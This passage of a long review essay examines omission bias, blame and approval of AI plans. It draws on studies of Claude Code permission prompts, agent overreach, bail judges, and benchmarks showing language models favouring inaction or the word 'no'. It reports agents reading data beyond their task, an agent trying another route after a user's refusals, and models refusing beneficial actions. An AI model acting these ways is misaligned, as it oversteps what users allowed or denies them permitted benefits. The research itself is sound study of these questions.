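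The other three studies, with about 1,500 people in total, found larger gaps of 9 to 14 points. The gap appeared both when the team had lent irresponsibly and when it had discriminated, and it was almost as large for a minor filing error as for a serious wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to autonomy. People saw the AI system as less free to choose than a colleague, so they gave the human more of the responsibility. Beliefs about the AI system's mental abilities did not explain the gap.

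In the fourth study, participants who judged somebody else rated that person's responsibility at about 64 when the teammate was an AI system, while participants who judged themselves in the same position rated their own at 56. An approver who predicts blame from how responsible she would feel may therefore underestimate it. The researchers did not preregister these studies, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the gap appeared in all four.

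People sometimes blame the AI system itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which 199 mock jurors divided the fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. They could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself. About 36% blamed the AI system. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

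In many cases, some of the AI system's share of the blame went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed the system. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and found it in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI system, depending on how they calculated it. A hospital manager who hopes to blame the planner for a bad schedule could end up with some of that blame herself once lawyers are involved. She is only partly like the users in these stories, though, because she reviews a plan that the hospital's own system has produced.

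The loan studies suggest that approvers can shift less blame to an AI system than to a colleague, which in Vravosinos's model would make them more cautious. But the participants judged a past mistake without having to make an approval decision themselves.

### One button or six

The choices on the screen can also change how responsible an approver feels. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. On each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen showed six actions, and an AI system greyed out any it classified as unsafe. Some participants could choose from all six, and others from only four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last flight, every available action led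 to a crash.

Participants with only one action available felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference, so people seem to have needed only some choice to feel responsible. The single option improved safety in the first nine flights because it was always the right one.

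In an experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants with one available action could accept or reject it, much like an approver with one plan. They rejected it in only about 3% of their decisions. This is some evidence that people approve plans easily, but rejecting the action couldn't save the drone, so Faas and colleagues call rejection a "pseudo-choice". A manager who rejects a new schedule, by contrast, can keep using the old one.

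The loan and drone results both fit the idea that people feel responsible when they could have done otherwise. Working with AI increased people's sense of responsibility in the loan case, where the officer was free to question the AI system, whereas an AI system's restrictions reduced it in the drone case, where the overseer with one button had almost nothing to decide. If the hospital shows its manager five schedules and gives her a week, she will probably feel that the decision is hers. If it shows her one schedule at the end of a long shift, with no practical way to keep the old one, she may approve it and feel that somebody else made the choice, though her colleagues might think she made it.

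### Regret about asking a machine

*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) examined regret about the choice of whom to ask for help. The 245 participants included in the analysis, all UK residents, imagined being new employees at a consulting firm who had to write a market analysis. They could use an AI tool such as ChatGPT or ask a senior analyst. Participants read which option their manager or colleagues usually chose, then which one they themselves had chosen in the scenario. The client was unhappy with the report, and participants rated their regret from 1 to 5. The table combines the manager and colleague versions because their results did not differ significantly.

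| | Others at the firm usually ask an analyst | Others at the firm usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The employee used AI** | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| **The employee asked an analyst** | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Using AI brought more regret than asking the analyst in both kinds of firm, but the difference was smaller where AI use was normal. Norm theory predicts that employees who asked an analyst at a firm where people normally use AI would also feel more regret, yet their regret hardly rose. This may be because they could blame the analyst, a recurring theme in their written answers, while the AI users had no such excuse.

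Kornowicz and colleagues compare their results with a 2022 paper by Bogard and Shu, who found that going against the norm mattered more than using AI. In some of Bogard and Shu's cases, people preferred the algorithm once using it was the norm. Those cases involved medicine and sports betting, so the importance of norms may depend on the kind of decision.

The regret may also have come mostly from taking a shortcut, rather than from using AI. Participants often explained the choice of AI by saying that it was quicker and easier. An employee whose shortcut led to a poor report has a reason to regret it, whether the shortcut was an AI tool or an old template. The hospital manager doesn't face this problem if the AI system sends her a plan she didn't ask for. Her closest equivalent is asking the AI system for a schedule instead of asking the head surgeon, who could share the blame if the schedule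 failed.

### Separating the explanations

A manager who refuses an AI plan usually leaves the default in place, disagrees with the AI system, and keeps to normal practice. To predict how people will judge her, it helps to know which of these they respond to. The experiments on blame and regret for choices involving AI cover different parts of this question.

| Experiment | Acting or not acting | Agreeing or disagreeing with AI | Keeping to or leaving normal practice |
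|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemotherapy dose** | The physician acts in every version | Varies | Varies |
| **Brain bleed** | The radiologist misses the bleed in every version | Varies | Stays the same |
| **Market analysis** | The employee asks for help in every version | Doesn't arise, because the employee picks one adviser | Varies |

The chemotherapy experiment provides the best evidence that disagreement and unusual practice each add to blame. Neither that experiment nor the radiology studies compared an act with an omission, so they can't show whether people still judge omissions more leniently, as they did in older experiments, when an AI system has advised acting. In both cases, disagreeing with the AI system also meant being wrong, and outcome bias alone could make disagreement look bad if participants only see cases where it failed.

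A better experiment could use two hospital schedules, A and B, both of them new, so that neither is the status quo. The hospital's software has one of them loaded and will start it on Monday unless the manager switches to the other. In every version, the manager ends up with schedule A, and a patient dies after the hospital postpones his operation. Three details vary:

- A was already loaded, or the manager switched to it.
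- The AI system recommended A, or it recommended B.
- Most similar hospitals use A, or most use B.

This gives eight versions, and each reader would see one and rate how much the manager is to blame. If readers blame action more than inaction, the ratings will be higher when she switched to A. If they blame disagreeing with the AI, the ratings will be higher when the AI recommended B. If they blame unusual practice, the ratings will be higher when most hospitals use B. The schedule, the patient and the manager's motives are the same in every version, so they can't explain a difference in ratings.

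The ending should also vary. Some readers would learn that the patient would have lived under schedule B, some that he would have died anyway, and some would not be told either way. If overruling the AI system brings extra blame only when B would have saved him, then readers would be blaming the manager for a mistake that turned out to matter, and a manager who overruled the system correctly would have little reason to fear blame.

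With about 800 readers, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2) for any one of the three details, because every reader counts towards all three comparisons. Testing whether one detail changes the effect of another would take many more readers. For instance, readers might excuse an omission when the AI system had no objection to it but not when the system had warned against it.

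How readers assign blame wouldn't show how approvers decide, so a second group would have to choose between the schedules themselves, with evidence about each one, knowing that readers could reduce their pay afterwards. If they followed the AI system's recommendation even when their own evidence clearly favoured the other schedule, fear of blame would be causing wrongful approvals. If they tended to keep whichever schedule the software had loaded, the person who set up the software would have more influence over the patients' care than the manager.

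## What people do when they review AI plans, actions and recommendations

Programmers who use AI agents answer requests for approval all day, and the company that runs an agent can count their answers. These counts show what approvers do, whereas the experiments on blame mostly show what other people think of approvers afterwards. Other evidence covers doctors, teachers and judges, who receive a recommendation and then make the decision themselves.

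### Commands and plans in Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it waits for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), whereas users with a strong omission bias would refuse many of them. Users are more critical of the plans Claude Code presents, and reject 39% of them.

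The 39% may not support the hypothesis, because a user who rejects a plan may only want a change to it and may approve the next version a minute later. The hospital manager would be doing this if she sent the schedule back because it overlooked a surgeon's holiday. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were good, so the figure doesn't measure how many refusals were wrongful.

The 97% is ambiguous too, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. To find out whether people were checking the commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

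Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with "auto mode" for most subscribers, so it had a reason to want manual review to look weak. In auto mode, commands run unless an automated check blocks them. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, and they weren't working on their own projects. They may have assumed nothing bad could happen, and the dangerous command in fact never ran. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully.

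Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. A reviewer who refused everything would have blocked 100%, so judging an approver also requires knowing how many harmless commands it blocks, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for auto mode. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of this gap.

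Approval fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some probably clicked without reading. Others may have read the command and trusted the agent anyway, which would be automation bias. The test can't separate the two, but both lead to wrongful approvals, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

People who approve nearly everything can still refuse some prompts wrongly. Suppose that 1 in 100 prompts is dangerous and that users stop 13.6% of those, as the testers did. Out of 10,000 prompts, users would refuse 300, but only about 14 of those refusals would stop a dangerous command. Many of the other 286 commands, which weren't dangerous, might deserve refusal for another reason, such as having nothing to do with the task, but some would probably have been useful.

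### People who switch off the questions

The approval rate leaves out requests that never reach a user. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. These users changed the default from waiting for consent to going ahead without it.

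*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had allowed all actions in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader might not have understood it. Because these are all reports of problems, they don't show how often review works.

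Letting users write their own rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and seven were "overreach", such as reading the user's bank activity to help plan a trip budget. Some participants approved actions one at a time, some had an automated reviewer, and others wrote rules about actions such as spending money or deleting things. The rules blocked less overreach than either other method. Participants set most of their rules to "ask" and explicitly approved most of the overreach as it came up. They had at most 13 prompts, so approval fatigue probably doesn't explain the result.

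In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem gets worse with time, because long use of AI systems wears down the attention and skills that reviewers need. Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation. If they are right, an approver who starts out too cautious may not stay that way.

### The reasons programmers give

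For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer agents' requests, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The table gives some of the survey results.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow an action that only reads information | 98% |
| More likely to allow an action in an isolated environment | 82% |
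| More likely to allow access with clear limits | 81% |
| Less likely to allow an agent to delete files | 69% |
| Less likely to allow an action that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never allow full administrator access | 56% |

Most of these are sensible reasons for refusing a request. The practitioners also cared about whether they could undo an action, which agrees with Arrow and Fisher's argument that irreversible projects need a higher standard. One interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes, but still preferred to delete things personally even when an agent had a good reason to delete them. Distrust of the agent explains this preference better than omission bias does, because the interviewee was willing to carry out the deletion.

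Practitioners also admitted approving requests without much thought. About a fifth said they approved requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and didn't read any of the code. Although 48% said they read permission requests carefully, people tend to overstate their diligence, and the Claude Code testers' results suggest that some of them do.

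Fear of blame doesn't appear among the main reasons in the study. The closest finding is that 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. At work, a manager might ask who approved a command that deleted customer records, but work projects may also matter more. The survey's answers came mostly from the interviews, and people may not volunteer that they are protecting themselves, so not finding fear of blame among the main reasons is weak evidence that it has no effect.

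A refusal may not stop what the user objected to. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference, because tired users approve things they don't want.

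### Doctors who discount an AI result

Some professionals resist AI even when nobody is likely to blame them for using it. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care doctors six invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated each patient's chance of infection before and after seeing a test result. Some doctors saw results from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, while the others saw results from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records.

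Huang and colleagues told the doctors that both tests detected 80% of infections and gave a negative result for 60% of uninfected patients. A doctor who initially puts the chance of infection at 50% should therefore raise it to 67% after a positive result from either test and lower it to 25% after a negative one. The table compares these figures with what the study's estimates imply for a typical doctor who starts at 50%.

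| Result | Correct new estimate | After a dipstick | After the AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Across all cases, dipstick results changed the doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI tool's results changed them 41% less. About a third of the doctors who saw the AI tool's results largely ignored them, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. Doctors who used the AI tool responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but gave its negative results too little weight.

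This resistance favoured treatment. Doctors who had decided to prescribe an antibiotic were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. If the AI tool is as accurate as the dipstick, some of their patients would take antibiotics they don't need. These doctors weren't avoiding action, though they may have been sticking to their first decision.

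Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick helps rule out an infection, but have not learned a similar rule for an AI tool. They also considered whether the doctors were afraid of missing an infection. That fear should have made a negative AI result change the doctors' estimates less than a positive one, but both changed them by about the same amount.

None of the doctors mentioned liability when they explained in writing how they had used the AI tool. Denmark compensates injured patients without assigning responsibility to an individual doctor, and it has almost no malpractice lawsuits. The doctors who ignored the tool more often said that they didn't trust it or couldn't see how it worked. A hospital manager could refuse an AI schedule for the same reasons, even if her board promised never to blame her.

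However, the doctors had no real patients to worry about, and a doctor may fear a colleague's criticism without fearing a lawsuit. Distrusting the AI might also be sensible outside the experiment, where nobody can guarantee that a tool is as accurate as its maker claims.

### Teachers who leave a harsh mark too low

In another experiment, teachers deferred more to a wrong mark when it was attributed to an AI system, but only when the mark was too low. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a pupil's exercise that had already received 5 out of 10. The 5 was attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved a 2. The teachers then entered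 the mark they thought was fair.

| The existing mark of 5 was | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%, when the mark was too harsh, but made no significant difference when it was too lenient. Distances don't show how many teachers left the 5 unchanged. A teacher who did so would have been 3 points away from the fair mark, so the average teacher corrected a good part of the error under either label.

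The harsh case is a mild form of wrongful approval. Fear of complaints doesn't easily explain it, because pupils are more likely to complain about an unfairly low mark than an unfairly high one. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI grader seemed more competent. But they asked about competence only after the teachers had entered their marks, so some answers may have been justifications.

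Each teacher reviewed one exercise with the right and wrong answers already marked, so fatigue and difficulty can't explain the result. Teachers were more likely to let an AI system's harsh error stand, even though the marked answers showed it was wrong.

### Judges with someone else to blame

Bail judges face almost the same imbalance as the hospital manager, because people can see a mistaken release but not a mistaken detention. A judge can keep defendants in jail by setting money bail they can't pay. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that lenders face the same imbalance when they grant or refuse loans.

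In Kentucky, a court officer would call the judge to describe the case, and could mention whether a checklist had rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how officers calculated risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

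In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. Before the law, 90% of defendants had a low or moderate rating, but judges released only 32% without money bail. For defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, the recommendation made release without money bail 30% to 40% more common. This estimate accounts for the law also making judges consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored.

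Albright explains the change with a model in which a judge cares about her reputation. She sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake > chance of detention × cost of detaining

As a hypothetical example, suppose that money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and that the judge loses 1 point for detaining someone and 10 for a visible mistake. She then sets money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 5%. If the recommendation halves the penalty for a mistake, because she can say that she followed the legislature's advice, her threshold rises to 10%. The same thing happens in the approval formula when the approver takes a smaller share of the blame for harm.

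Albright's data show that the recommendation itself affected judges' decisions. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even among defendants facing minor charges with no risk factors, about whom judges learned little from a low rating. But nobody measured how much blame judges expected. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature, or because they had to give a reason for overriding it. A hospital's AI supplier would also provide less protection from blame than a state legislature, which has the authority to set policy.

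Elections test the effect of public scrutiny more directly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. This supports the premise that the prospect of blame changes what gatekeepers decide. Because detaining these defendants both followed the algorithm and looked tough, the finding doesn't show which of the two the judges wanted.

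Rejecting a recommendation can also do harm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Fear of blame may explain some of those overrides, but judges can also be overconfident in their ability to assess a defendant.

### Why some reviewers approve and others resist

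The table sorts the cases by four of the features that could explain why Claude Code users approve nearly every command while the Danish doctors discounted good information.

| Reviewers | Stakes | Number of requests | If the reviewer does nothing | Could others trace harm to the reviewer? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code users, commands** | Usually low, sometimes serious | Dozens or hundreds a day | The command waits | Often | Approved 97% |
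| **Claude Code users, plans** | A whole task | Probably far fewer | The plan waits | Often | Rejected 39% |
| **Danish doctors** | Invented patients' health | Six cases | No default, an answer is needed | No | Moved 41% less on the AI result |
| **Greek teachers** | An invented pupil's mark | One exercise | No default, a mark is needed | No | Deferred more to a harsh AI mark |
| **Kentucky judges** | A defendant's freedom and public safety | A regular part of the job | No default, a decision is needed | After a release, but not after a detention | Followed lenient advice more often |

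The number of requests is the best-supported explanation, because the testers' refusals declined within the same kind of session. It could also help explain why users reject so many more plans than commands. But it may account for only part of that gap, because a plan is easier to read than a command and rejecting one is a normal way to improve it. It can't explain the difference between the doctors and the teachers, who all saw very few cases.

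Higher stakes seem to make people rely more on their own judgment. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, ran four studies in which 1,445 online workers classified simple images. Many followed wrong AI advice on images they could classify perfectly on their own, partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with the AI. They followed it less when they thought their decisions had large real-world effects. This fits the practitioners' extra care with deletions, but not the Danish doctors, who resisted even though the patients were invented.

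Claude Code users approve almost every command that needs their consent, even though refusal is the omission and the default would predict more refusals. One likely reason is that a programmer's own work stops until she answers. The lost benefits in the approval formula fall on her, so she has a strong reason to approve. The hospital manager can refuse the new schedule and carry on as before, while patients lose the benefits.

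Judges are influenced by whether others can trace harm to them, but the effect depends on which decision they can defend. The recommendation to release made leniency somewhat easier to defend, while an approaching election pushed judges towards detention. The Danish doctors resisted the AI tool even though they had little legal blame to fear, so fear of blame isn't necessary for resistance. They also had their own diagnosis to rely on and lost nothing by ignoring the tool.

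When the hospital manager considers one new schedule, she is more like the doctors and judges than the programmers, because she has an existing way of working and loses little by refusing. If the AI system instead asked her to approve a hundred small changes a day while surgeons waited for each answer, she would be more like a programmer, and wrongful approval would be the bigger worry. This comparison is only suggestive, since the cases differ in many other ways, including profession, country and the kind of AI or algorithm.

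### Refusals of good plans under different levels of blame

None of these studies varied the blame people would face and measured how often they refused AI plans known to be beneficial. The Claude Code data don't show which refused plans were good. The Danish study fixed the quality of the AI tool's advice but didn't vary blame. The election study comes closest to varying blame in real decisions, but it concerns recommendations to detain people, and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

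An existing experiment could be adapted to fill the gap. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's requests. Some requests were unsafe and others legitimate, so the researchers could count both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. They varied how much information the screen showed and how it was organised.

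A new version could keep the screen the same and vary which decisions reviewers have to explain. One group would have to explain any approval that caused harm, another any refusal of a legitimate request, and a third neither. If fear of blame causes wrongful refusals, the first group should refuse more legitimate requests than the third. If having to explain approvals just makes people more careful, the first group should refuse more unsafe requests than the third, but no more legitimate ones.

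## Tests of inaction preference in AI models

A language model could screen an AI system's plans and pass on to the hospital manager only those it approves, or she could ask a chatbot what to do. In Drexler's open agency model, some AI systems criticise other systems' plans, and an automated check in Claude Code already blocks some commands without asking the user. A screening model that favours inaction may reject good plans before the manager sees them. Hundreds of hospitals could also use the same model and so share its bias, whereas omission bias varies from person to person.

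### Dilemmas for people and models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how people and language models answered moral dilemmas. The first of its four studies used 22 dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285 people. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 set the greater good against a moral rule, and included dilemmas about whistleblowing and assisted suicide. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost.

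The models were more altruistic than people were in the first group of dilemmas and favoured inaction more than people did in the second. Dolan reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so the fact that many such rules forbid actions doesn't seem to fully explain the preference.

Cheung and colleagues found the same preference in a preregistered study with 474 people and in another, with 491 people, that used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. In both studies, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

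404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports results from questions such as one about a person who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. In the Reddit dilemmas, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" wordings, while the difference for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

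A preference for inaction and a preference for the word "no" would lead to different advice. The table shows what three imaginary advisers would tell the hospital manager about the new schedule.

| Default | The manager asks | Adviser who favours the schedule | Adviser who favours inaction | Adviser who favours "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The schedule waits for her consent** | Should I approve it? | Yes | No | No |
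| | Should I leave it unapproved? | No | Yes | No |
| **The schedule starts unless she vetoes it** | Should I veto it? | No | No | No |
| | Should I let it start? | Yes | Yes | No |

The adviser who favours inaction always supports the default, so whoever sets the default determines which advice the manager gets. The adviser who favours "no" opposes whatever the manager suggests. She could tell the three advisers apart by asking all four questions, but not by asking only one.

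### The effect of chatbot training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one fine-tuned (trained further) as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably come from fine-tuning models as chatbots.

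Maier told PsyPost that companies had caused the biases by training models on what they and their users considered good behaviour. He added that people's ratings of individual answers aren't enough to detect the problem. Someone who reads a thoughtful answer advising a worker not to quit may rate it highly without knowing that the model would also advise the worker not to stay.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covered only one family of models and doesn't show which part of the chatbot training matters. Raters might like cautious advice, or training models to refuse harmful requests might also affect how they answer harmless questions.

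### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, OMIT, that presents every dilemma in two frames. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, leaving it badly injured and suffering, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first frame, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the model must say whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects, and the model must say whether to stop the friend.

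A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first frame and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, because the model chooses inaction in both frames even though the outcomes are opposite. They count two "yes" answers as action bias. A model that answers "yes" and then "no" consistently favours killing the deer, and one that answers "no" and then "yes" consistently opposes it. They treat both patterns as unbiased, because the test does not assess which outcome is better.

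The paired frames also separate omission bias from status quo bias. A model biased toward the status quo would leave the deer alive in both frames, which counts as consistent. *CogBias* (2026), another test of language models, puts the two biases in the same category.

Lee and colleagues also give a medical example. A model with omission bias might advise a patient to go ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advise against scheduling the same operation if the patient hasn't yet done so.

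Lee and colleagues started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection and dropped 19 in which neither option was clearly inaction. They had a language model rewrite the other 661, which gave 657 usable pairs. They instructed it never to make the person about to act the decision-maker's boss, because a model taking the test might then decline to intervene out of deference. Another model answered each pair five times, following a different school of moral philosophy each time, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. The researchers kept the 218 pairs where at least one school consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite.

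They tested eight models on these pairs and later added five more, marked with an asterisk in the table.

| Model | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
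| GLM-4.6* | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat* | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3* | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o* | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The numbers ending in B give a model's size in billions of parameters. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model showed less omission bias, though Lee and colleagues warn against treating this as a general law. Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o chose action in both frames more often than inaction in both. A hospital that screened plans with one of these three models might have more problems with needless interventions than with needless refusals.

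These rates are high partly because of how Lee and colleagues chose the dilemmas. In a random sample of all 657 pairs, the first eight models averaged about 17% omission bias instead of 30%, and the five added models averaged 7.5% instead of 16.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 17.9% to 8.3%.

### Prompts that change the bias

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the first eight models to think before answering. The table gives the average results.

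| Instruction | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Give a tentative answer, argue against it, then answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Give a tentative answer, imagine the opposite default, then answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

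Thinking step by step halved omission bias but more than doubled action bias. Lee and colleagues followed 517 cases in which a model had at first chosen inaction in both frames. After thinking step by step, the models became consistent in 270 of these cases, still chose inaction in both frames in 174, and switched to action in both frames in 73. Llama 3.1 70B became less consistent overall. Its share of matching outcomes fell from 84.4% to 74.8%, even though its omission bias also fell slightly.

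Stating a moral principle first reduced omission bias in most models, but Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 49% to 90%. Imagining the opposite default raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate from 6% to 68%, even though it seems like a direct remedy for the bias.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model asked for a tentative answer tends to choose inaction and then generates reasons for it. People in the accountability research did something similar when they had to explain a decision after committing to it. A hospital that wants its screening model to be less cautious should therefore test any new instruction under both defaults, because even an instruction that sounds sensible could make the bias worse.

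### Inaction or the word "no"

In both of OMIT's frames, "no" means inaction. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that favours inaction from one that favours the word "no", just as the manager couldn't tell those two advisers apart by asking only "Should I approve it?" and "Should I veto it?" Some of the omission bias that Lee and colleagues report may be the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. In an early version of Cheung and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was the only model that didn't lean towards "no". It also had the lowest omission bias of the 13 models in OMIT.

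*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models tended to answer "no" whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examined the preference for "no" in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Huang collected about 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. He varied whether the question asked if the model approved or opposed a course of action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. He measured the influence of each on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible effect).

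Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last. With neutral labels, it showed no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed. Huang could use fewer than half of the planned sets of yes-or-no answers from this model, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But Lee and colleagues also asked this model yes-or-no questions without letting it explain its answers, so part of its 17.9% could come from its pull towards the word "no".

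Reasoning reduced the combined pull on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.91 to about 0.21, and all the effects on Claude Opus 5 were small when it reasoned as much as possible. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the opposite tendency, a pull of 0.42 towards agreeing with the question even when the labels were neutral. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing one verb, the pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, which could be chance. A screening model like this might approve or reject a plan depending on how the hospital's software phrases the request.

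Huang sorted the answers by whether they favoured the greater good or a moral rule, not by whether they favoured action, so his results can't show whether the newest models still prefer inaction. They show only that a yes-or-no question is a poor way to find out. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' moral judgments.

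Huang had more success when he asked models to state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. The models made a clear choice in 97.5% of cases, and two classifying models agreed 99.3% of the time. The hospital could ask its screening model for a written recommendation too. That would remove the bias toward the word "no", but a model that prefers inaction could still recommend it.

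### From dilemmas to hospital plans

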